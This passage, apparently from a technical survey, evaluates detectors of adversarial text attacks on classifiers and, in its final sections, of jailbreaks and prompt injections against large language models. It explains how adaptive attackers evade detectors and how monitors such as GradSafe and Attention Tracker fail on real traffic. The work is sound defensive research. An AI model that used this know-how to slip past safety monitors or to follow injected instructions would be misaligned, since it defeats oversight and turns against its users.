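The next table applies this formula to the setting above, to TextDefense's result on TextFooler with a threshold of 0.09, and to a hypothetical detector with far fewer false alarms.

| Share of texts that are adversarial | 96% true, 12% false positives | 79% true, 4% false positives | 95% true, 1% false positives |
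|---|---|---|---|
| One in two | 89% | 95% | 99% |
| One in ten | 47% | 69% | 91% |
| One in a hundred | 7.5% | 17% | 49% |
| One in a thousand | 0.8% | 1.9% | 8.7% |

The first row describes most published tests. The same detector's F1 falls from 92% in that row to 14% when one text in a hundred is adversarial. For half of its alarms to be right in that case, a detector that catches 96% of attacks could flag at most 1% of clean texts. Few papers report how many attacks their detectors catch at such a low false alarm rate, and the usual benchmark figure is based on a rate of up to 10%.

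Mosca and Rando-Ramirez advise lowering the threshold where missed attacks would be disastrous, particularly if attacks are infrequent and false alarms do little harm. The second condition makes sense, but infrequent attacks are a reason to raise the threshold. With 100 attacks among 10,000 texts, lowering WDR's threshold from 0.5 to 0.15 would catch three more attacks and cause about 710 more false alarms.

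An operator who sets the threshold on clean texts alone needs many of them if the permitted false positive rate is low. With 1,000 texts and a limit of 0.1%, the threshold would depend on the single highest score. Alternatively, the operator can set the threshold by how many posts staff can read. If moderators can read 200 of 10,000 posts a day, the threshold is the score that 2% of posts exceed, and the useful measure of a detector is how many attacks are in that 2%.

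Some false alarms are useful. Detectors that respond to texts near the decision boundary also tend to flag clean texts that the classifier gets wrong, and a person who reads one of these can correct its label. This doesn't justify a high false positive rate, though. ALBERT had correctly classified at least five-sixths of the unaltered SST-2 reviews that UAPAD flagged.

### What to do with a flagged text

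The simplest policy is to reject flagged text. Gao and colleagues recommend a "detection-discard strategy", in which the service drops adversarial texts before they reach the classifier. Detectors that use only the target model cannot skip the classifier, because they must run it to compute their scores. Rejection does harm when the message comes from a genuine customer rather than a spammer. It could also distort a survey of opinions, because reviews with mixed opinions are among the most likely false alarms. Discarding every flagged review would make customers look more divided than they are.

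A service can instead send flagged texts to a person. Rusert describes a moderation system in which the classifier first rejects posts it labels abusive. The detector checks only the posts that pass, and a moderator reads any post it flags, along with the labels from both programs. This order saves queries and focuses on the attack that matters most to a moderator, abuse disguised as harmless text. It does not help the author of a harmless post that the classifier rejects by mistake.

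The moderator's workload depends mainly on false alarms. If reading a post takes 30 seconds, the 1,284 alarms in the first example take almost 11 hours, or nearly seven minutes for each attack found. Rusert warns that too many false flags could lead moderators to distrust the detector or a company to abandon it, and an attacker can trigger them on purpose.

A second, slower automatic check can reduce the number of texts that reach a person. Suppose the first detector catches 96% of attacks and flags 12% of clean texts, and the second, run only on flagged texts, catches 98% and flags 10%. If their errors were independent, the pair would catch 94% of attacks and flag 1.2% of clean texts. With 100 attacks among 10,000 texts, the pair would raise 94 true alarms and 119 false ones, so 44% of alarms would be right. The second detector could be slower than the first because it would run on only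 1,284 texts.

Different detectors' errors probably aren't independent, because many detectors have trouble with the same uncertain texts. If two detectors both react to low confidence, requiring both to flag a text would remove few false alarms. The false alarms of a density detector and one based on odd wording should overlap less. Running both on the same clean texts would show how much they overlap.

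*Repairing Adversarial Texts through Perturbation* (2022) first compares the outputs of two classifiers. If these differ enough, it starts a slower second step, generating altered versions of the text one at a time until a sequential statistical test finds enough support for one label. Easy texts therefore need fewer versions than difficult ones.

*Alert-ME* (2023) decides which flagged texts need human review. It replaces suspicious words, selects the best new version and runs its detector again. If the new version looks clean and its label differs from the flagged text's, the system accepts the repair without review. If the new version looks more adversarial than the flagged text, the system requests human review. This saves reviewers work, but if a clean text were flagged by mistake and the repair changed its label, it would get a wrong label that nobody checks.

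### Text from another source

A classifier trained on one kind of review often has to label another, which is a particular risk for a detector that relies on the target model. Shen and colleagues took BERT models trained on Amazon, Yelp or IMDb reviews, attacked each model on the two kinds of review it wasn't trained on, and measured the detector's AUC. The table gives the AUC averaged over the TextBugger, TextFooler and PWWS attacks.

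| Model trained on | Tested on | Accuracy on clean text | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yelp | 93.8% | 0.944 |
| Amazon | IMDb | 90.4% | 0.928 |
| Yelp | Amazon | 92.2% | 0.980 |
| Yelp | IMDb | 89.2% | 0.922 |
| IMDb | Amazon | 89.2% | 0.944 |
| IMDb | Yelp | 92.6% | 0.900 |

The AUC stays at 0.90 or above throughout. The Yelp model did better on Amazon reviews than on Yelp reviews, for which Shen and colleagues report an average of 0.966. They suggest this is because the altered Amazon reviews lay closer to the model's decision boundary. Length may also matter, since each model had a higher AUC on the shorter set of unfamiliar reviews. Accuracy explains the order less well, because the IMDb model was more accurate on Yelp reviews but detected attacks on them less often.

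This is a mild test of unfamiliar text, because all three datasets contain reviews and the task is always to tell praise from criticism. The AUC also can't show whether the old threshold still works. Even with a high AUC, TextDefense might lose accuracy on new text if the threshold stays the same, as the sharpness detector did. A less accurate model is probably unsure about more of the clean texts, and each of those could cause a false alarm. Reporting the false positive rate at a threshold of 0.05 for all six pairings would show whether the threshold still works.

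### Transferred attacks and online classifiers

An attacker who can't send many queries to the target model can train a similar model, called a surrogate, create adversarial text that fools it, and send that text to the target. Shen and colleagues trained surrogates on reviews that the target models had not seen. The results below are averages over the three attacks.

| Target model | Surrogate | Attack success rate on the target | Average AUC |
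|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Amazon | 70% | 0.926 |
| Amazon | Yelp | 63% | 0.835 |
| Yelp | Amazon | 56% | 0.888 |
| Yelp | Yelp | 55% | 0.871 |

TextDefense does worse on transferred attacks than on direct ones, where its AUC on these datasets is usually above 0.95. This is probably because a direct attack stops searching just past the target's decision boundary, while a transferred one stops just past the surrogate's, which may be well beyond the target's. Shen and colleagues attribute the differences between the rows to how well each model generalises. They don't report the target's confidence in the transferred texts, which would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

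In these tests, 22 to 50% of transferred attacks failed to fool the target, but those that succeeded were harder to detect.

Zhu and colleagues argue that RTD-Guard suits commercial services, but their evidence comes from benchmark tests on a workstation. Shen and colleagues came closer to working conditions by running TextDefense on three online sentiment classifiers whose training they knew little about. The services responded slowly, so the team used transferred attacks on Amazon reviews.

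| Classifier | Accuracy on clean text | Attack success rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symanto | 89.8% | 20–38% | 0.82–0.84 |
| NLPTown | 97.0% | 21–31% | 0.88–0.91 |
| CardiffNLP | 93.4% | 13–18% | 0.88–0.95 |

The least accurate classifier again gave the detector the poorest signal. Some of these figures may rest on few texts. If each attack started from 500 reviews, as in the main tests, a 13% success rate would leave only about 60 altered texts. Shen and colleagues also excluded services that process the model's scores before returning them, so the results apply to the services best suited to the method.

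They conclude that TextDefense can make rented classifiers safer, but they give no true or false positive rates for this test. An AUC of 0.82 means that a clean review outscores an altered one in 18% of pairs, so false alarms would probably be frequent. A customer who runs the detector from outside would also pay for every extra query. If the provider charges per request, checking ten words per text would multiply the bill by 11.

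### Services that return only a label

Black-box detectors differ in how much of the output they need. WDR uses the margin between raw scores, which a customer can calculate exactly from unrounded confidences, because the difference between two raw scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their confidences. Rounding is a bigger problem because it can make the margin impossible to recover. The original review in the WDR example had a margin of 6.89, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.999, so a service that rounds to two decimal places would return 1.00 and 0.00. Rounding should affect TextDefense less, since the scores that reveal an attack are often above 0.05 and the scores lost to rounding are mostly those of clean texts.

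If the service returns only a label, TextDefense's formula cannot distinguish adversarial text from normal text. Deleting a word either changes the label or doesn't, so every word importance score is 1 or 0. Both values contribute 0 to the importance entropy, so every text has an entropy of 0.

Instead, the customer could count the deletions that change the label. If the model labels an altered text with a hidden confidence of 0.56, any deletion that lowers the confidence by more than 0.06 changes the label. A clean text at 0.99 would need a drop of more than 0.49. The count would still detect many altered texts near the boundary, but it would miss texts slightly further away, where deletions move the confidence without changing the label. An attacker would therefore need fewer extra edits to escape detection.

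VoteTRANS needs only labels, so this setting does not affect it, but Zhu and colleagues left it out of their main accuracy tests because it needs so many queries.

### Moving the detector to a smaller model

Even with two sampled words, TextDefense triples the number of runs, which is a lot of computation when the classifier is very large. Shen and colleagues recommend training a small surrogate of the classifier and running the detector on that. If the surrogate needs a tenth of the computation, checking ten words takes 11 runs of the surrogate, about as much computation as one run of the large model. The total computation per text would then roughly double instead of rising elevenfold. A surrogate would also give customers confidence scores when the service returns only labels.

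The evidence for this proposal is indirect. Shen and colleagues base it on their transfer experiment, in which the target model detected texts made to fool a surrogate. The proposal reverses the roles, so the small surrogate would have to detect texts that fool the large classifier, including those that don't fool the surrogate itself. In the transfer experiment, between a fifth and a half of the altered texts failed to fool the second model. If the surrogate labels such a text correctly and with high confidence, TextDefense would find little unusual in it and let it through.

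The two models' labels would differ on exactly those texts, so comparing them is an obvious addition. *Repairing Adversarial Texts through Perturbation* warns against simply flagging every disagreement. Two classifiers that are each right 95% of the time can disagree on up to 10% of clean texts. The system therefore measures how far the two sets of confidences differ, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

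$$D = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the two models' confidences in label $i$. If one model is 99% confident in "positive" and the other 97%, $D$ is 0.009. If the figures are 56% and 95%, $D$ is 0.66, although both models give the same label. In one of the paper's examples, an altered film review fooled both classifiers and its divergence still exceeded the threshold.

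However, a surrogate is a second model, which the operator has to train, store and replace whenever the classifier changes. Using one would remove the main practical advantage that Shen and colleagues claim for TextDefense over defences such as DISP. TextDefense would still be independent of particular attacks, because the surrogate learns the classifier's ordinary task and needs no adversarial examples.

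## Attackers who know about the detector

Most of the detection rates reported so far come from attack programs that try only to fool the classifier. An attacker who knows about the detector can look for edits that also keep the detector's score below its threshold. Even an attack-agnostic detector can fail against such an attacker. TextDefense, for example, doesn't depend on how attackers choose words, but it does depend on the classifier's output changing sharply when words are deleted from the altered text, and the output changes much less for far-boundary examples.

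Tramèr (2021) argues in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that most papers on image detectors show that a detector catches a few fixed attacks, then conclude that it is robust against all attacks. Researchers later defeated many of these detectors with stronger attacks. For text, Rusert (2025) found that attackers can also provoke false alarms in WDR, FGWS and UAPAD while the classifier still labels the text correctly.

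### TextDefense against nine informed attacks

Shen and colleagues tested TextDefense against an attacker who knows about it and tries to evade it. They ran nine attack programs, each limited to changing 20% of a text's words to keep it readable. An attack succeeded if it fooled the classifier without TextDefense flagging it. The reported percentages are consistent with a test on 480 texts.

| | No detector | Threshold 0.07 | Threshold 0.06 | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.04 |
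|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler succeeds | 83% | 37% | 31% | 21% | 11% |
| PWWS succeeds | 81% | 32% | 23% | 16% | 8% |
| TextBugger succeeds | 69% | 34% | 26% | 15% | 8% |
| DeepWordBug succeeds | 62% | 15% | 11% | 5% | 2% |
| BERT-ATTACK succeeds | 61% | 24% | 20% | 15% | 8% |
| BAE succeeds | 37% | 13% | 10% | 5% | 3% |
| Text resists all nine attacks | 8% | 45% | 53% | 65% | 75% |
| Clean texts flagged | – | 9% | 11% | 14% | 17% |

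TextDefense makes attacks harder, but much less so when the attacker knows about it. At a threshold of 0.07, it caught 95% of ordinary adversarial texts from TextBugger and TextFooler. If it missed 5% of TextFooler's successes, about 4% of all TextFooler's attempts would get through, compared with 37% when the attacker knew about the detector.

An attacker can also try several programs on the same text. At a threshold of 0.04, the best single program succeeded on 11% of texts, but at least one of the nine succeeded on 25%. The most useful figure in the table is therefore the share of texts on which all nine failed. That share is an upper limit on the detector's robustness, because a tenth program might succeed on some of the remaining texts. Shen and colleagues don't describe how they adapted the nine programs to the detector, so it is hard to judge how close they came to the strongest possible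 attack.

Lowering the detector's threshold from 0.07 to 0.04 raises the share of texts that resist attack from 45% to 75%, but it nearly doubles the share of clean texts wrongly flagged as adversarial.

### Comparison with adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the classifier instead of adding a detector. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, describe the basic version, in which a program attacks some of the training texts and the model learns from the originals and the altered versions, both with the correct label. If $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $A$ is the attack, training minimises the average of

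$$L(\theta, x, y) + \alpha \, L(\theta, A(\theta, x, y), y),$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much the altered texts count.

Attacking thousands of training texts is slow. Yoo and Qi's method, A2T, speeds this up by ranking words by gradient instead of deletion and checking similarity with a smaller network. Attacking 1,000 film reviews took A2T 5,988 seconds and TextFooler 17,268. A2T first trains the model normally for one pass through the data. Before each of three further passes, it attacks the current model and adds altered texts equal to 20% of the training set.

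The other method in the comparison is Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble (DNE), from *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2020). During training, DNE replaces each word's vector with a random weighted average of the vectors of the word and its synonyms. It also searches for the averages that raise the loss most. To classify a new text, DNE makes several versions of it with averaged vectors and combines the model's predictions.

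Shen and colleagues attacked models protected by each method. TextDefense used a threshold of 0.06. The average share of words changed is in brackets.

| Protection | TextBugger succeeds | TextFooler succeeds | PWWS succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% (28%) | 95% (10%) | 92% (8%) |
| DNE | 75% (32%) | 83% (10%) | 76% (7%) |
| A2T | 67% (29%) | 87% (15%) | 86% (10%) |
| TextDefense | 54% (42%) | 60% (15%) | 46% (12%) |

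TextDefense lowers the attacks' average success rate from 90% to 53%, while DNE and A2T lower it to 78% and 80%. TextBugger has to change far more words to get past TextDefense, as Shen and colleagues say of attackers in general, but TextFooler changed about 15% of the words against both TextDefense and A2T.

The methods also have different drawbacks. At this threshold TextDefense flags about 11% of clean texts, which someone then has to handle. An adversarially trained model labels every text, but the training may make it less accurate on clean ones. The comparison includes neither the false alarms nor any loss of accuracy, so it shows which method stops more attacks but not which one an operator should prefer. An operator could also use both, although adversarial training had no consistent effect on detection when Moon and colleagues tried it with GradMask.

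A model can look much stronger when the attacker doesn't adapt to it. In Yoo and Qi's own tests, BERT trained with A2T correctly labelled over 70% of the IMDb and Yelp reviews that had been successfully altered to fool an ordinary BERT. But when Shen and colleagues attacked an A2T-trained model directly, the three attacks succeeded on 67 to 87% of texts.

### Two success rates for one threshold

Shen and colleagues say the TextDefense figures in this comparison are the success rates from the nine-attack test at a threshold of 0.06, but the numbers don't match. TextFooler succeeds on 31% of texts in the first test and 60% in the second, TextBugger on 26% and 54%, and PWWS on 23% and 46%.

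The 2023 version of the paper gives no reason, but it may be that the attacks were no longer limited to changing 20% of the words. TextBugger changed 42% on average to get past TextDefense, so that limit can't have applied in the comparison. Removing it would also explain why the attacks did better against unprotected models in the comparison, with TextFooler succeeding 95% of the time instead of 83%.

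If this explanation is right, removing the limit on changed words roughly doubles the attack success rate against TextDefense at the same threshold. The claim that 75% of texts resist all nine attacks would then hold only for attackers who change at most a fifth of the words. Whether a real attacker would accept that limit depends on the text, since a heavily misspelled insult is more likely to keep its meaning than a review reworded with loose synonyms.

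### Why a robust detector implies a robust classifier

Tramèr proved that a detector robust to changes of size $e$ can be turned into a classifier robust to changes of size $e/2$, though running that classifier may take an impossibly long time. Building a robust detector is therefore closer in difficulty to building a robust classifier than it seems, even though a detector only has to flag an altered input and needn't find the right label.

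Here "detector" means the classifier and its detector together, a system that either labels a text or rejects it. It is robust on a text $x$ with true label $y$ if it meets two conditions:

1. It accepts $x$ itself and labels it $y$.
2. It either rejects or labels $y$ every text within distance $e$ of $x$.

The first condition rules out a detector that simply rejects everything.

The new classifier receives a possibly altered text $\hat{x}$. If the detector accepts $\hat{x}$, the classifier outputs the detector's label. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches all texts within distance $e/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and outputs that text's label. If it finds none, it guesses.

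Suppose the detector is robust on $x$, and an attacker has changed $x$ into $\hat{x}$ by at most $e/2$. If the detector accepts $\hat{x}$, its label is correct by the second condition. If it rejects $\hat{x}$, the search must find something, because $x$ itself lies within $e/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different text $x'$ first. By the triangle inequality, which says that a detour is never shorter than the direct route,

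$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{e}{2} + \frac{e}{2} = e.$$

So $x'$ is within distance $e$ of the original, and since the detector accepts it, its label must be $y$. The classifier is therefore right on every text where the detector is robust.

For text, the distance could be the number of words that differ. If a detector is robust to ten word substitutions and an attacker changes five words of a 100-word review, the classifier searches the texts that differ from the altered review in at most five words. The original is among these texts, and they all differ from it in at most ten words, so any that the detector accepts has the right label. With 20,000 alternatives for each word, about $2.4 \times 10^{29}$ texts have exactly five changes, which is far too many to check.

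A robust classifier can also be turned into a detector. If the classifier is robust to five word substitutions, the detector can reject any text if replacing five or fewer words can change its label. If an attacker changes ten words and the altered text gets the wrong label, undoing five of the changes gives a text that is five substitutions from both the original and the altered version. The classifier labels this text correctly, so the detector rejects the altered version. VoteTRANS replaces one word at a time and compares labels, which covers a very small part of the search this detector needs.

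### Using the theorem to check published claims

Tramèr uses the theorem as a plausibility check, not as proof that robust detection is impossible. The new classifier needs enormous computation but no more training data than the detector, and researchers know of no way to make classifiers much more robust through computation alone. If a detector's results imply a classifier far more robust than any known one, its designers have either made an unrecognized breakthrough or tested the detector against weak attacks.

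Of 14 published image detectors, 12 implied such a classifier. They include the three whose methods researchers later adapted to text.

| Image detector | Accuracy its results imply for a classifier at $e/2$ | Accuracy of the robust classifier used for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimensionality, on handwritten digits | At least 99% | 72% |
| Mahalanobis distance, by Lee and colleagues, on CIFAR-10 | At least 81% | 59% |
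| Uncertainty and density, by Feinman and colleagues, on CIFAR-10 | At least 43% | 36% |

Results for detectors with a mathematical guarantee closely match the theorem's factor of two. One certified classifier was correct on 39% of CIFAR-10 images for any change of up to 4/255 per pixel, and a certified detector achieved 37% for changes up to twice as large (8/255).

Tramèr often had to combine separate error rates to get figures like those in the table. The share of inputs on which a detector isn't robust is at most the sum of its false positive rate, the rate at which it misses attacks and the classifier's error rate on clean inputs. In the nine-attack test of TextDefense at a threshold of 0.04, attacks succeeded on 25% of texts, and the detector flagged 17% of clean ones. Ignoring the classifier's errors on clean texts, TextDefense was therefore robust in Tramèr's sense on between 58%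 and 75% of texts, depending on how much those two groups overlap. At a threshold of 0.07, the range is 36% to 45%.

If the nine attacks were as strong as any attack could be, the theorem would turn the first result into a classifier that withstands changes to 10% of the words on at least 58% of texts. Nobody has run all nine attacks on DNE or A2T with a 10% limit, so it isn't clear whether such a classifier would be surprising.

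### Where the theorem fits text poorly

Counting changed words gives a proper distance, but it makes robustness impossible for many texts. "The plot was dull" and "The plot was gripping" differ by one word and have opposite labels. A detector that is robust on the first text must reject the second or label it negative, but to be robust on the second, it must accept that text and label it positive. No detector can do both, so a useful definition has to count only changes that keep the meaning.

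Restricting attackers to synonyms causes a different problem. Two permitted changes in a row can add up to one that isn't permitted, so the triangle inequality fails. For example, "flat" can replace "dull", and "level" can replace "flat", but "level" is a poor substitute for "dull". If an attacker changes "dull" to "flat", the classifier from the proof searches the synonyms of "flat" and may find the version with "level", which the detector accepts. The detector's guarantee covers only synonyms of "dull", so its label for this version may be wrong. Tramèr points out the same problem with images in which the attacker covers a patch of adjoining pixels.

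When an attacker replaces a word, DNE mixes in synonyms of the substitute, which may overlap little with those of the original word. Zhou and colleagues therefore also train the model on synonyms of synonyms, with less than half the weight of direct synonyms.

One fix is to define the distance between two texts as the smallest number of single synonym swaps that turn one into the other. Going from "dull" to "level" then counts as two. The triangle inequality holds again if every swap is also allowed in reverse, which isn't guaranteed when each word's synonyms are its eight nearest neighbours, as in DNE. But a detector robust in this sense must also handle chains of synonyms that drift away from the original meaning, and published tests don't measure that. So for text, the theorem gives a reason to doubt very strong claims, but not a way to calculate exactly how strong a claim is.

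### What a convincing test would report

In a convincing test, researchers would first state what the attacker can see, such as the detector's score or only its decision, and how many queries the attacker may make. They would also describe how they adapted each attack to the detector and show that the attack success rate stops rising when the attacker gets more queries. If the rate is still rising when the queries run out, the result reflects the query limit as much as the detector's strength.

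Evaluations should also vary the limit on how many words an attacker can change. Testing TextDefense at 10%, 20% and 40% would have shown how much of its resistance depends on that limit. Independent readers should check whether the altered texts that evade detection keep their original meaning.

The main figure should be the share of texts for which the system accepts and correctly labels the original and every attack in the set fails. Researchers should set the detector's threshold on separate clean texts before the attacks begin, and include at least one setting with a false positive rate of 1% or lower. They should also measure how many false alarms an attacker can cause. An adversarially trained classifier, tested with half the permitted number of changes, would give a baseline. Results reported only as an AUC can't be compared with this baseline.

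## Detecting attacks on large language models from their own responses

Most attacks on large language models that generate text are jailbreaks or prompt injections. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to draw out an answer that the developers trained the model to refuse. A prompt injection hides instructions in something the model reads for its user, such as an email, so that the model follows the attacker instead. These attacks don't have to be slightly altered copies of harmless texts, and they can't work by changing the model's label for a text, because the model has no fixed set of labels.

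*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) groups detectors that use signals from the protected model by whether those signals are hidden states, gradients, output scores or responses to altered inputs. Detectors for classifiers use the same four signals.

### Language models as classifiers

The two settings overlap when someone prompts a language model to act as a classifier, for instance to label a review "positive" or "negative". *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) attacks such classifiers by replacing words with synonyms, and counts an attack as successful if the model answers with the wrong label. *Large Language Model Sentinel* (2024) uses the same criterion to evaluate a restorer.

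The word-level detectors should work on a prompted classifier with small changes. WDR, which removes one word at a time, could compare the model's raw scores for the words "positive" and "negative". Robust density estimation could use the hidden state from which the model produces its answer. But nobody seems to have published a test of either detector, or of TextDefense, in this setting.

The closest work is *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026). One of its three component detectors measures the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities over the whole vocabulary and rejects inputs above a threshold set separately for each dataset. This is a version of flagging low confidence, but splitting probability between spellings of the same label also raises the entropy. A model that divides its probability equally between "positive" and "Positive" has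 an entropy of 0.69 (using natural logarithms), although all of its probability is on one label. Summing the probabilities of each label's spellings first would avoid this.

### Deciding what counts as an attack

A generated answer is harder to check than a label flip because it requires a judgement. That judgement can vary from run to run, since the model may refuse a prompt once and comply the next time.

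Many tests therefore label prompts by their intent. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026), which detects jailbreaks from the way entropy changes between a model's layers, does not address whether a jailbreak works. A detector tested this way is counted as correct when it flags a harmful request that the model would have refused anyway. Other researchers judge whether an attack worked by searching the answer for stock refusal phrases or asking another model to rate it. For prompt injection, the criterion is closer to a label flip, since the attack succeeds if the model performs the injected task instead of the user's.

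### Gradients that oppose safety training

*GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) pairs each prompt with the answer "Sure" and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights. This gradient shows how to change the weights to make "Sure" more or less likely. For a harmful prompt, making "Sure" more likely means undoing some of the safety training, so different harmful prompts should produce similar gradients.

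To find where this happens, GradSafe needs only two harmful and two harmless prompts. It cuts the weight matrices of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, into about 2.5 million rows and columns. For each one, it averages the gradients of the harmful prompts to get a reference $g_j$, then measures the cosine similarity of every prompt's gradient to that reference. It keeps a row or column if the average similarity is more than 1 higher for harmful prompts than for harmless ones, for example 0.9 against −0.2. About 200,000 pass. The score of a new prompt $x$ is its average similarity over this set $J$:

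$$S(x) = \frac{1}{|J|}\sum_{j \in J} \cos\big(\nabla_j \ell(x, \text{“Sure”}),\, g_j\big).$$

Xie and colleagues tested the detector on XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones designed to test whether models refuse too readily. At a threshold of 0.25, it caught 190 of the unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged about 32 of the safe ones. GradSafe's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.936, compared with 0.889 for Llama Guard, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned to recognise unsafe text, and about 0.44 for random scores. On the version of Llama 2 without safety training, GradSafe fell to 0.574, which supports the explanation but also means that the detector is limited by the quality of the safety training it relies on.

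### GradSafe on real conversations

*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) tested GradSafe on 537 conversations in which people had jailbroken a model over several turns. The detector scored groups of consecutive user messages and kept the highest score. The target model was Llama 3.1 8B.

The result depended heavily on the harmless conversations used for comparison. The AUC was 0.98 against 183 conversations written by another language model, with three messages per group, but 0.76 against 2,000 real ones from WildChat, a collection of chat logs. The threshold that worked best on the synthetic conversations flagged 9% of them but 91% of the real ones.

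Part of this gap has causes other than realism. Sheta and colleagues matched the real conversations to the attacks in length, but most of the synthetic ones were only two messages long, which gave the detector fewer chances to find a high score. They also found some jailbreak templates among the supposedly harmless WildChat conversations and left them in, so a few of the alarms counted as false were correct. Neither cause is likely to account for a false positive rate of 91%.

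Scoring each message separately worked best, with an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.74 for scoring the whole conversation at once. Sheta and colleagues suggest that harmless messages dilute the gradient of the harmful one. Dilution can't fully explain the results, because on Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, scoring the whole conversation worked better, though every AUC was below 0.60. On 149 successful conversations from an automated attack, the best AUC on Llama was 0.50.

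Even the best setting caught only 51% of the human-written attacks at a false positive rate of 10%. If one conversation in a hundred were an attack, only about 5% of the flagged conversations would be attacks.

*Beyond AUROC* (2026) raises the same concern about other detectors that read a model's internals, because their behaviour may depend on the reference and calibration data as well as the prompt. In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used XSTest to fix the threshold of their hidden-state detector. This allows a fair comparison between attacks, but XSTest consists of short, purpose-written prompts, so the threshold may not suit real traffic either.

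### How easily a refusal changes

Gradient Cuff measures whether small changes to the input alter the model's willingness to answer. Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Gradient Cuff*, define the refusal loss as the probability that the model does not refuse a prompt. They estimate it from $N = 10$ sampled answers:

$$f(x) = 1 - \frac{\text{number of refusals}}{N}.$$

The detector first rejects any prompt that the model refuses more than half the time. For the rest, it adds random noise $\mu u_i$ to the input vectors, samples ten more answers, and repeats this for $P = 10$ noise directions. The estimated gradient is

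$$g(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{P} \frac{f(x + \mu u_i) - f(x)}{\mu}\, u_i, \qquad \mu = 0.02,$$

and the detector flags the prompt if the length of $g(x)$ exceeds a threshold. The idea resembles loss sharpness, with refusals in place of a label's loss.

The test used 100 harmful requests, disguised in six ways, and 100 ordinary questions. The researchers chose the threshold using separate harmless questions, aiming for at most 5% false positives.

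| Protected model | Caught by the first step alone | Caught by both steps | Ordinary questions flagged by both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 70% | 88% | 2.2% |
| Vicuna, 7 billion parameters | 30% | 74% | 3.4% |

The second step adds most on Vicuna, which refuses fewer of the disguised requests by itself. But some of the step's signal may come from chance. If the model refuses a prompt 30% of the time, the refusal rates in two samples of ten answers typically differ by about 0.2 without any noise in the input. Dividing by 0.02 turns that into a slope of 10. For a question that the model never refuses, the difference is always zero. The second step may therefore partly detect prompts that the model refuses only some of the time, much as some detectors for classifiers partly detect low confidence. Setting the noise to zero but still dividing by 0.02 would show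 how much of the score comes from sampling.

In a test with informed attackers, the share of prompts caught on Vicuna fell from 69% to 36% for one attack but hardly changed for the other two.

### Confidence in the first token

Another signal, which takes less compute, is the model's confidence in the first token of its answer. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025) observed in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* that jailbreaks often lower this confidence. To widen the difference between jailbreaks and ordinary prompts, they put a short instruction such as "You are a good Assistant" before every prompt and divide the model's raw scores by a number called the temperature before converting them to probabilities.

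Adjusting the temperature can change which of two texts has the higher confidence when the model chooses from a whole vocabulary, but not when it chooses between two labels. In the paper's example, raw scores of 10, 9 and 1 give a top probability of 0.73 at a temperature of 1, and scores of 10, 8 and 8 give 0.79. At a temperature of 2, these become 0.62 and 0.58, so the order reverses.

On prompts from the attack program AutoDAN, first-token confidence alone had an AUC of 0.87 for Llama 2 but 0.16 for Vicuna, which was usually more confident on attack prompts than on ordinary ones. With both additions, the AUCs rose to 0.96 and 0.80, and the instruction produced nearly all of Vicuna's gain. Low confidence is therefore a less dependable sign of attack in these language models than in classifiers.

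*Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) passes the probabilities of the first five tokens to a support vector machine, a simple classifier trained on successful attacks. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) tracks the model's uncertainty through the prompt, token by token, and flags an attack when the accumulated increase becomes too large. The method also helps locate the text the attacker added. Its F1 score was higher than the best competing baseline's on all six models tested.

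### Attention and injected instructions

Suppose an application tells a model to judge the tone of a review, and the review contains an order to print "hacked" instead. Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, found that such an order draws attention away from the original instruction. A language model has hundreds of attention heads, each of which decides how much to draw on every earlier token. The detector adds up the attention that the last token of the prompt pays to the instruction $I$, averages this over a set $H$ of selected heads, and flags the input if the result is too low:

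$$\mathrm{FS} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h \in H}\;\sum_{i \in I} \alpha_i^{h},$$

where $\alpha_i^h$ is the attention that head $h$ pays to token $i$.

Hung and colleagues chose the heads using 30 sentences written by GPT-4, with and without a simple injected command. They kept the heads whose attention to the instruction dropped clearly and consistently when the command was present, about 0.3% of those in Llama 3. On two sets of short prompts, the AUC was between 0.97 and 1.00 for five models.

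*Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026) repeats the test on agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling tools and reading the results. It also introduces AttnDA, which replaces the average over a few heads with a linear classifier that weights all the heads. The table gives average AUCs for the same five models.

| Test set | Attention Tracker, synthetic sentences | AttnDA, synthetic sentences | Attention Tracker, examples from the test set's source | AttnDA, examples from the test set's source |
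|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts (deepset) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Banking and Slack tasks (AgentDojo) | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| Tool results (InjecAgent) | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Emails (LLMail-Inject) | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

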